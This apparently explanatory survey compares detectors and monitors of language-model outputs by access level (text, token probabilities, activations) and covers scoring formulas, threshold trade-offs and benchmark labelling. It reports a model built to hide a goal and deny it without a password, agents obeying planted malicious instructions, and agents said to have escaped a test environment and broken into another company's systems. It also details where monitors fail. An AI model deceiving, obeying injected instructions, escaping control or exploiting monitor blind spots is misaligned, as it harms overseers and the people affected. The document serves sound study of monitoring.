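# Comparing detectors and monitors of language model outputs when they have different access to the model

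## What is an output monitor, and what can it be allowed to see?

An output monitor is a program that reads a language model's output and flags text that looks false, harmful or otherwise unwelcome. The model being monitored is called the target model. A detector is any system that scores the target model's output for some property. It becomes a monitor when someone connects it to a model in use and acts on the scores.

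Detectors differ in how much access they have to the target model. Some get only the finished text, while others also get the probabilities that the model computed while writing, or the numbers inside it. More access seems likely to improve detection, and people outside the AI companies want to know whether it does, because access is hard to get. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an ongoing dispute in which auditors ask for deeper access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy.

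### From a wrong answer to an alarm

In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source language model, was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

Someone who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to doubt it, because each is a plausible date. The three together are suspicious, because a model that had learned the date would presumably repeat it. A very simple detector could score the answers by comparing them in pairs and taking the share of pairs that disagree. Here all three pairs disagree, so the score is 1. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.5, above which the detector raises an alarm, this score raises one. The operator's software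 might then withhold the date, attach a warning or send the question to a person.

Real detectors compute subtler scores, but the last step is nearly always a simple comparison with a threshold. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) defines this step as a rule that returns 1 (hallucination) or 0 (factual), depending on which side of the threshold the score falls. Low scores indicate hallucination in this rule, whereas high scores indicate high risk in most detectors.

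The same example shows how a detector can fail. Kalai and his co-authors also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model always answered 2 or 3. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so if nine of the ten had been the same number, only 9 pairs would disagree. The score would be 0.2, and the detector would not flag the answers even though all of them were wrong. Disagreement measures how much a model's answers vary, which is only a proxy for whether they are false.

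### What detectors look for

Most work on detectors concerns one of four properties: false or unsupported statements, harmful content, deception, and machine authorship.

Researchers usually call false or unsupported statements hallucinations, but an unsupported statement can be true. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and note that a common alternative definition includes any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the original document is a hallucination only under the second definition.

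Harmful content includes instructions for making a weapon. With an agent (a language model that can use software tools and take actions), the harm may lie in what the model does next. The boundary of what counts as harmful is vague. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that much safety research relies on the principle that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". That principle may work for a single team, but it's a poor basis for comparing detectors from two teams.

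Deception depends on the model as well as the world. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), defines a lie detector as a method that takes a statement and classifies whether it is a lie *for the model in question*. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays were false, but they look like guesses. They would be lies only if the model had somehow stored the right date and produced another. The text alone may not settle which it was, and this is a large part of the case for looking inside. To illustrate the problem, FAR.AI built a model that slips the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions and denies having any hidden goal unless the questioner supplies a password. A monitor that could only interview this model would collect denials. (The habit is in plain view in the physics answers, to be fair, for anyone who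 knows to look for it.)

Machine authorship differs from the other things a detector might look for because the text may have nothing wrong with it. The detector judges whether a person or a language model wrote the text, so a "bad" output is one that a model wrote. The detector's user, such as a teacher, often doesn't know which model would be the target.

### Three levels of access

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, sorts detectors into three classes by the signals they use. These classes suit detectors of the other properties equally well.

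A detector with black-box access gets only text: the prompt, the output and perhaps further outputs that the target model produces for the same prompt. Examples include the birthday detector above and prompted monitors, which are separate language models instructed to read and judge the target model's text. The term "black-box" restricts only what the detector gets from the target model, not how the detector processes that text. Wilson and Akrout's detector, for example, passes the text through a second, open model and analyses the resulting vectors, but it still counts as black-box because it gets only text from the target model.

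Gray-box access also lets a detector see probabilities from the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. With these probabilities, a detector might need only one answer about the birthday instead of three. If the model had given the "03" in "03-07" a probability of only 0.06, say, that answer would look like a guess.

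White-box access adds the target model's internal states. Monitors most often use its activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. Developers train it on activations from many outputs already labelled true or false, so that it learns to tell the two groups apart, and then apply it to new outputs. On the birthday question, a probe would read the activations at the tokens of the date and return a score, without the model having to answer the question again.

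Goyal and colleagues divide access into cumulative levels. The first level is the reply text, the second adds word probabilities, and further levels add hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working inward. This ordering is useful for experiments because a researcher can add one level at a time and see what changes.

The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before an answer, doesn't need its own access level, because a person or a prompted monitor can read it like any other text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the raw chain of thought under black-box access. But not every monitor is shown it, so two black-box detectors can have very different amounts of information. One might receive only the date "03-07", while the other receives the same date after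 a paragraph in which the model considers several birthdays and picks one.

Papers define the colour names differently. Charnock and his co-authors class viewing activations as grey-box access, and reserve "white-box" for evaluators who can also change a model's internal states or compute its gradients, the signals that guide training. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), written for people who investigate AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for someone who has the logs, the system prompts and the records of tool use but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. A probe is therefore a white-box detector in *OpenHalDet* but could be a grey-box one for Charnock, and an investigator with grey-box access in the forensic sense might have no token probabilities. Listing what a detector received is safer than using any of these labels.

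### Who has which access

The table shows the usual case for a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. An API is the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a model on the provider's computers.

| | Text | Chain of thought | Token probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business customer using an API | Yes, with its own prompts and logs | If the provider shows it | From some providers | No |
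| Outside evaluator | Yes, as a rule | Sometimes | By special agreement | Rarely |
| Reader who has only the text | The output, often without the prompt | No | No | No |

The first and last rows are uncontroversial, but the customer's row is less clear. Wilson and Akrout write that commercial APIs commonly expose token probabilities but not internal states. In the same paper, they call gray-box methods impractical for many commercial models behind restricted APIs. Both can be true because providers differ, but a customer can't count on having the probabilities.

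Sources disagree more about outside evaluators. Vadlamani and colleagues list grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors, and grey-box or white-box access as typical for regulators. Charnock and colleagues surveyed the published evaluation reports of frontier AI companies and found that outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought. The second account is probably more accurate for the most capable commercial models, and in one recent case access was more limited than either paper describes. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model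 involved.

Companies have reasons for limiting access. Charnock et al. point out that an outsider can use even harmless-looking log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers. They think companies can manage much of the risk, for example by running the evaluator's tools on their own servers so that the weights never leave.

The table's distinctions disappear for an open model, because anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and read the activations. But the people who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday used the DeepSeek app, so they had black-box access even though the model's weights are public. Access depends on how the detector is connected to the model, so the same model can be a black box in one study and a white box in another.

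### The four outcomes of an alarm

Once a threshold is set, a detector either raises an alarm or doesn't, and the output is either bad or not, which makes four possible outcomes. For example, in an invented test, a chatbot answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 100 wrong, and a detector judges every answer.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
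| Acceptable answer | 45 (false alarm) | 855 (rightly passed) | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad outputs that the detector flags, here 80/100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, here 45/900, or 5%. Of the 125 alarms in this test, 80 were correct, or 64%. An FPR of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are correct, because the FPR is a share of acceptable outputs, not of alarms.

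That last figure depends heavily on how common bad outputs are. Suppose the chatbot improves and gets only 20 questions in 1,000 wrong, while the detector's two rates stay the same. The detector catches 16 of the wrong answers and raises 49 false alarms on the other 980, so about three in four of its alarms are mistaken.

The operator can move the threshold. Raising it might cut the false alarms in the first test from 45 to 9, an FPR of 1%, but the detector would then catch 60 wrong answers instead of 80. The right setting depends on how much harm a miss does and how many false alarms the people who answer them can tolerate. A TPR is nearly worthless without its FPR, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%.

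### Why published scores are hard to compare

If one paper reports a score of 0.85 for a black-box detector and another reports 0.90 for a probe, the probe's access to activations may not explain the gap. The two papers probably used different target models, and that alone can decide the result. Li and colleagues ran two well-known probes on the same collection of question-answering datasets, with the same labels and code. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random bad output scores above a random acceptable one, with ties counted as half. Both probes scored 0.81 when the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, but when it was the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, one scored 0.76 and the other 0.66.

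Studies also differ in whether they label whole responses or individual sentences. Li and her co-authors had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each response as a whole. Wilson and Akrout's test datasets include WikiBio, in which human annotators labeled each of the 1,908 sentences in 238 machine-written biographies, or about eight sentences per biography. An eight-sentence biography with one wrong sentence would count as a single hallucination under the first scheme, and as one wrong sentence and seven correct ones under the second.

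A monitor's results also depend on how its threshold is chosen. Wilson and Akrout report some of their results at whichever threshold makes the result best, which an operator can't do in practice. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed the thresholds before the test. The monitor had to predict from an agent's activations whether the agent would obey a planted malicious instruction it had just read. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once, a failure that the AUROC alone could not have predicted. Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed 40 such cases to count, so the zero is better read as a warning than as an estimate.

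The detectors also differ in what they can access. If the probe in the second paper beat the black-box detector in the first, the activations may have helped, or the probe's paper may have had an easier target model, more lenient labels or a threshold chosen after seeing the results. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to run both detectors on the same outputs, with the same labels and at the same false alarm rate, and vary only what each detector receives.

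## How does a detector turn text, probabilities or internal states into a score?

Two detectors with the same access can compute very different things, so a fair comparison has to start with what each one does. Most of the methods below look for false statements. Many of the formulas come from Li and colleagues, who reimplemented 16 detectors to benchmark them on the same outputs. Some of their versions differ from the originals, and a few of the differences matter.

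### Scores from text alone

The simplest detector uses the target model's stated confidence in its answer. Li and colleagues prompt the model with the question and its own answer, and request a number between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the answer is completely correct. The score is one minus that number, so a stated confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. If the reply contains no usable number, their software uses a confidence of 0.5. The method fails when the stated confidence has little to do with whether the answer is right, and the computation includes no check for this.

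Comparing repeated answers, as the birthday detector did, avoids relying on the model's opinion of itself. But two long texts almost never match word for word, so the comparison has to work on meaning. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write a short biography and then sampled 20 more biographies from the same prompt. They checked each sentence of the original against every sample. In one version, the checker is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It produces a raw score for implication, z_e, and one for contradiction, z_c, which the detector turns into a probability:

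P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the samples. If 15 samples give 0.9 and 5 give 0.1, the sentence scores 0.7. Another version prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, then averages the answers, with "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1.

The two versions can give different scores to a true detail that the other biographies leave out. The second version scores it as suspicious because the samples don't support it. The first excludes the "neither" category, so its score depends on how the NLI model splits the remaining probability between the other two categories. Like the birthday detector, both versions miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

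A prompted monitor needs no further answers from the target model. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) places the passage in a prompt that asks whether it contains, for example, violence, and requests a "Yes" or "No". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar monitor to look for cyberattacks in users' input. The monitor's reply is already a decision, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. To get a score, the operator can ask the monitor for a number or use the probability it assigns to "Yes". Using that probability still requires only black-box access to the target model, because the probability comes from the monitor.

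Prompted monitors depend on their instructions, although Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement. They also depend on the information they have. A monitor can detect violence from the passage alone, but it needs the correct date to detect a wrong birthday.

### Scores from token probabilities

Manakul and colleagues explain why token probabilities might reveal a falsehood. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training data probably mentioned him often. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, and whichever one it picks is likely to be wrong.

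Perplexity turns this into a single number. For an answer of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading everything before it. The lowest possible value is 1, which means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Suppose the answer "03-07" has three tokens, and the model gave "03" a probability of 0.06 and the other two 0.9. Its perplexity is 2.74, compared with 1.11 if all three had been at 0.9. But if the "03" sits in a 40-token sentence whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.19. Manakul and his co-authors also score a sentence by its least likely token, which gives −log 0.06, or about 2.8, however long the sentence is.

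Neither score distinguishes uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Its token probabilities will be low at the start of the sentence, although it is not uncertain about which city is the capital.

Length-normalised entropy has the same problem, but it uses several sampled answers instead of one. The detector averages −log p over the tokens of each answer, then averages the results over all the answers. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token, and without the first average, long answers would look uncertain merely because they are long. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this correction for length has little theoretical justification. It assumes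 that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is doubtful when the question calls for a name and the model writes a paragraph. Li and colleagues' formula for length-normalised entropy doesn't show a division by length, so the name may refer to different computations in different papers.

A model can also grade its own answer. In the version by Li and colleagues, the target model reads the question and its answer and ends its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The score is one minus P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. This resembles stated confidence, but the number comes from token probabilities instead of the model's written text. When the probabilities are missing, the software reads the verdict from the text and assigns a score of 0 or 1. The detector then has only black-box access and can't rank one "Correct" answer above another.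 Both versions tend to miss falsehoods the model has learned, because the model is likely to label them "Correct".

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with the Paris problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question, and they use an NLI model to decide. The detector then computes

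semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of group g and the sum runs over all the groups. They illustrate the effect with three possible answers to a question about the capital of France: "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Once the two Paris answers are in one group, the entropy falls to 0.33.

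A detector can calculate each group's probability by counting the answers in it. If the target model answers a question five times and the answers fall into groups of 3, 1 and 1, the group probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is then 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With five answers, the entropy can range from 0, when all are in one group, to log 5, or 1.61, when each is in its own group.

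The detector can also calculate each group's probability from the likelihoods of the answers, by adding up the likelihoods within the group and dividing by the total for all the answers. Suppose the three answers that agree are worded differently and have likelihoods of 0.15 each, while the other two have 0.03 and 0.02. The group probabilities are then 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.39 instead of 0.95, although the five texts and their grouping are the same.

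The counting version needs only text, so it works with black-box access, whereas the weighted version needs gray-box access. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used the counting version for GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities at the time. The software by Li and colleagues weights samples by likelihood when likelihoods are available and equally otherwise, so a line in a results table could refer to either version.

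Access labels don't help much in telling which version of semantic entropy a paper used, because papers apply the labels differently. Li and colleagues call semantic entropy a gray-box method, while *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from few samples, calls the weighted version "white-box". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes token probabilities among its black-box signals. A reader has to check whether the formula includes likelihoods.

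Counting also has a statistical problem, because a small sample often misses some answers the model could give. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the counting version is too low on average at typical sample sizes, compared with a weighted estimate from 100 samples. The paper borrows a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. With n samples, k groups and f groups that contain a single sample, one estimate of the true number of groups is kn/(n − f). For the groups of 3, 1 and 1, this gives 3 × 5/(5 − 2) = 5, so the model may have two more answers that the sample missed. When every sample is different, as with the three birthdays, the formula divides by zero, so the paper uses another estimate.

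The score depends on how the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their NLI model's judgements by hand and found it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. But whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on why someone asked. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998. The detector put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

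Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different facts. Farquhar and his co-authors split a biography into single claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. The target model then answered each question three times. For each question, the detector computed the entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averaged the results over the questions.

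Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the method, aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that a different random seed could have produced a different claim. Token probabilities may also miss repeated errors, since a model that always gives the same answer probably assigns it a high probability. *From Tokens to Semantics*, which combines the two kinds of signal, reports that consistent, confident hallucinations remain difficult to identify.

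### Scores from internal states

A linear probe is the simplest white-box detector. It takes a vector of activations x and computes

score = σ(w·x + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With activations of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the score is 0.62. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. During training, an algorithm adjusts w and b until bad outputs score close to 1 and acceptable ones close to 0.

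SAPLMA, a hallucination detector, replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. The version by Li and colleagues has two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, and by default reads the last layer of the target model. It is trained on answers labeled "correct" or "hallucination". It may therefore catch errors that the target model makes consistently, which methods based on disagreement miss, but it also learns any other differences between the two groups in the training data. Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on hidden states, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets.

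Semantic entropy probes are trained without truth labels. According to *ShED-HD* (2025), their developers sampled several answers to each training question, computed the counting version of semantic entropy and labelled each question as high or low entropy. The probe learned to predict that label from the hidden states of a single answer, so it needs repeated samples only during training. Because it predicts semantic entropy rather than truth, even a perfect probe would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses. Li and colleagues, however, trained their version directly on hallucination labels, so their results for it describe an ordinary supervised probe and don't show how well the original method works.

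EigenScore measures disagreement between samples, as semantic entropy does, but it compares activations instead of meanings. The detector samples several answers and averages each answer's activations into one vector. It then computes the covariance matrix of these vectors and adds 0.001 along the diagonal to keep the calculation stable. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in different directions. If the vectors are nearly identical, most of the singular values stay close to 0.001 and the score is low. A model that repeats the same mistake will presumably produce similar activations each time, so EigenScore should miss such mistakes, as text-based methods do, despite its greater access to the model.

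Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for truth without labels by using pairs of opposites. The target model processes a statement twice, for example once marked as true and once marked as false, and a probe gives each version a probability, p₀ and p₁. If the probe tracks truth, one should be high and the other low. Training therefore minimises the average of

min(p₀, p₁)² + (p₀ − (1 − p₁))²

over many pairs. The second term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the first prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. A pair at 0.9 and 0.1 costs 0.01, a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 costs 0.25, and a pair at 0.9 and 0.9 costs 1.45.

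The formula has no term for truth, so a probe could reach a low loss by tracking any property that reliably differs between the two versions of a statement. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because swapping 0.9 and 0.1 in every pair leaves the loss unchanged. Li and colleagues use labelled examples to settle the direction, so their version still needs some labels.

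A probe can also read the activations of a model that is acting as a monitor. Tillman and Mossing gave a model a passage, asked whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt instead of using the model's "Yes" or "No" answer. They call this prompted probing. It requires an additional run of the model, unlike probing the activations that the model computed while writing the text.

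### One bad passage in a long text

A model produces activations for every token, but an operator usually wants one score for the whole text. The rule for combining the token scores can matter as much as the probe. Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a raw score of −2 and tokens in a harmful passage +4, before applying σ, and the threshold is 0. The table shows how five rules score a short text with ten harmful tokens in a row, a long text with the same ten, and a long harmless text in which the probe mistakenly gives one token +4.

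| Rule | 20 tokens, 10 harmful | 1,000 tokens, 10 harmful | 1,000 tokens, one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 1.00 | −1.94 | −1.99 |
| Highest token | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Attention weighting | 3.96 | 1.60 | −1.22 |
| Highest moving average | 3.99 | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.40 |

The mean catches the passage in the short text but misses it in the long one, where 990 ordinary tokens outweigh it. Taking the highest token score catches it in both, but lets a single mistake raise an alarm, and a longer text offers more chances for a mistake. The moving average, which at each token takes half the current score and half the previous average, reduces the effect of a single error, but not enough to prevent a false alarm in this example. The ten-token window classifies all three texts correctly, partly because it happens to be exactly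 as long as the harmful passage. A harmful passage of only three tokens would score −0.2 and raise no alarm.

Attention weighting averages the token scores but counts some tokens more than others, and the probe learns which ones. Each token gets a weight of exp(q·y), where y is the token's activation vector, usually after some processing, and q is a second set of learned weights. In the table, q·y is assumed to be 5 for tokens that score +4 and 0 for the rest, so each +4 token counts about 148 times as much as any other token. That is enough to detect the harmful passage in a text of 1,000 tokens, but in a text of 100,000 the score falls to −1.91 and the probe misses the passage again.

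Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. They replaced the weighted mean with the maximum, taking the maximum separately for each of several sets of learned weights and adding the results. But in the table, the maximum is the rule more prone to false alarms, so simple arithmetic isn't enough to tell which rule will work best for a given probe. They ran their probes on users' prompts rather than model outputs, although the same calculation applies to either.

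Some researchers combine the tokens' activations before the probe scores them, rather than scoring each token and combining the scores. With a linear probe and a plain mean, both orders give the same result. With a maximum, the results can differ, because taking the highest value of each entry across all tokens can produce a vector that no single token had. Tillman and Mossing tried this as well as using the last token's activations. They report that averaging rescaled activations over the passage did substantially worse than using the last token. Li and colleagues average over the answer by default, and this is less of a problem for short answers than for long summaries.

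Text-based detectors can also score a response by its worst sentence or by an average over its sentences. Of the SelfCheckGPT versions that Li and her co-authors implemented, the NLI version uses the worst sentence and the similarity version uses the average. One false sentence among eight could therefore dominate the NLI score but barely change the similarity score.

### Access, labels and extra samples

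Discussions of white-box and black-box detectors often treat three separate requirements as one: what the detector receives from the target model, whether its developer needs labelled training examples, and whether the target model must answer the same prompt several times.

| Method | Receives from the target model | Labelled outputs for training | Extra samples in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | No | No |
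| SelfCheckGPT | Text | No | Yes |
| Prompted monitor | Text | No | No |
| Wilson and Akrout | Text | Yes | No |
| Semantic entropy, counting | Text | No | Yes |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | No | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | No | No |
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probabilities | No | Yes |
| Semantic entropy, weighted | Text and token probabilities | No | Yes |
| SAPLMA | Activations | Yes | No |
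| Semantic entropy probe, original | Activations | No, but samples for training | No |
| EigenScore | Activations | No | Yes |
| CCS | Activations | Only to set the direction | No |

Stated confidence and P(True) need an extra query but not an extra sample, because the model evaluates its existing answer instead of generating a new one. However, the version of P(True) that Farquhar and colleagues tested also needs some labels and some extra samples, because its prompt includes a few training examples and alternative answers that the model generated.

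Wilson and Akrout's detector has black-box access but still needs labeled responses, much as SAPLMA does. It fits one mathematical model to the sequence of vectors from factual responses and another to the sequence from hallucinated ones, then checks which model better predicts the sequence from a new response. It needs only one response to compute a score. Even methods with "No" in the labels column may depend on labels indirectly. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy often use an NLI model, whose developers trained it on sentence pairs labeled for implication and contradiction.

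Extra samples can partly replace access to token probabilities. One version of SelfCheckGPT builds a crude language model from word counts in the sampled biographies, and uses it to estimate the probabilities that the target model's provider doesn't reveal. Manakul and colleagues argue that with enough samples, the estimates would approach the target model's own probabilities, though 20 biographies are far too few.

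If SAPLMA beats SelfCheckGPT on the same outputs, access to activations is only one possible reason. SAPLMA was also trained on labelled answers, while SelfCheckGPT used no labels but had 20 extra samples. Comparing SAPLMA with a text classifier trained on the same labelled answers would better isolate the effect of the activations, since both would use labels and a single response. For methods without labels, EigenScore and the counting version of semantic entropy are a better pair to compare, because both can use the same samples and only EigenScore uses activations.

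## Where do the test examples and their labels come from?

To test a detector, researchers need outputs to run it on and a label for each output. Both affect the result, so a score describes a detector together with a benchmark. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of benchmarks for hallucination detection, write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

S(d; B) = the average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over the examples in B

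where ℓ is an example's label, ℓ̂ is the detector's verdict after conversion to the same form as the label, and μ is the rule for comparing the two. The conversion is easy to overlook. If a detector scores sentences and the benchmark has one label per response, for example, the conversion includes the choice between the worst sentence and the average.

Belikova and Rykov describe benchmarks by how the errors got into the text (provenance), which kinds of error the labels distinguish (typology) and what unit of text gets a label (granularity).

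### How the errors arise and which ones count

In a natural benchmark, researchers give a model ordinary tasks and look for mistakes afterwards. RAGTruth, for example, collects answers based on supplied documents. Its errors resemble those an operator would meet, but nobody controls their number or kind. Other researchers make errors more likely without writing them. PsiloQA withheld the context that a model needed to answer, and HaluEval-Wild picked real user queries likely to cause failures. In a synthetic benchmark, researchers create the errors or the misleading documents themselves. FAVA-Bench, for instance, inserted false statements into text. Researchers can create as many errors of each kind as they want this way, but a detector may learn to recognise the method of insertion.

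Labels also differ in what counts as an error. SHROOM uses a single label for all kinds of hallucination. RAGTruth separates statements that conflict with the source document from statements with no basis in it, and divides each group into evident and subtle cases. FaithBench has a separate label for benign hallucinations.

The mix of errors in a benchmark can greatly change a detector's score. Suppose a detector catches 90% of contradictions but only 30% of unsupported additions. If 80% of the errors are contradictions and the rest are unsupported additions, it catches 78% of all errors. If only 20% are contradictions, it catches 42%. If the benchmark gives both kinds of error the same label, readers can't tell that the mix caused the difference.

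### Marking the place of an error

A benchmark can label a whole response, each claim in it, or the exact stretch of text (the span) that is wrong. To label claims, someone first has to split the response into them. "She was born in Leeds in 1985" could be one claim or two, so if only the year is wrong, the share of false claims is 100% with one claim and 50% with two. Researchers can usually combine span or claim labels into a label for the whole response, but they can't tell from a response label where the error is.

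Spans also pose a problem because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of model outputs in several languages, keeps each annotator's marks separate, so the effect of this disagreement can be measured. Belikova and Rykov used its 154 English test outputs, each marked by about eleven annotators. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and compared them with the characters that most of the other annotators had marked.

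They scored the comparison with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are right, and recall is the share of the reference that it found. The held-out annotators scored 0.288 when a span counted as right only if its boundaries matched exactly, and 0.653 when the researchers counted overlapping characters instead. A detector with an exact-match score of 0.3 on this test would therefore be doing about as well as a person.

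Belikova and Rykov propose another measure, Span Coverage F1, for cases where an annotator has marked a broad region and the detector finds a more specific error inside it. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span. Its recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span. The table applies three measures to an invented sentence, "The bridge opened in March 1932."

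| Detector marks | Annotator marked | Exact span F1 | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | "in March 1932" | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| "in March 1932" | "1932" | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| "9" | "in March 1932" | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |

The first two rows show that the new measure lowers a detector's score for marking too much but not for marking too little. Its main weakness is in the last row, where marking one character earns full credit. Belikova and Rykov tested this on Mu-SHROOM by marking a single character in each reference span. These marks covered 3.1% of the reference characters on average and scored a perfect 1.000. The researchers recommend reporting the measure next to one that counts overlap.

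The choice of reference also affects the scores, even when the annotators' marks stay the same. Replacing the majority's marks with every character that any of the other annotators had marked raised Span Coverage F1 from 0.410 to 0.750 and lowered exact span F1 from 0.288 to 0.071.

### Labels from word overlap

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often compare each answer with a reference answer automatically. A common tool is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order and computes an F1 score from its length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines how hallucination detectors' scores change when researchers stop using ROUGE-L.

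Following earlier work, the study labels an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so only one of the answer's twelve words matches. Precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, so the study labels this correct answer as a hallucination. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the wrong answer "23 episodes" shares one of its two words with the reference, "24 episodes". It scores 0.5, so the study labels it as correct.

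The researchers ran two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on about 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and once with GPT-4o-mini. They gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it output "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". On one dataset, NQ-Open, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% using the ROUGE-L labels and 39.0% using the GPT-4o-mini labels.

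The next table gives the mean AUROC of several detectors over the three datasets, in the setting where the models saw no example answers.

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
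| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Changing the labels reverses a comparison between levels of access. EigenScore, which reads activations, beats semantic entropy on both models when the labels come from word overlap, but loses to it on both when they come from the judge. Someone using the same answers and detectors could therefore conclude either that activations are worth having or that they aren't, depending on the labels.

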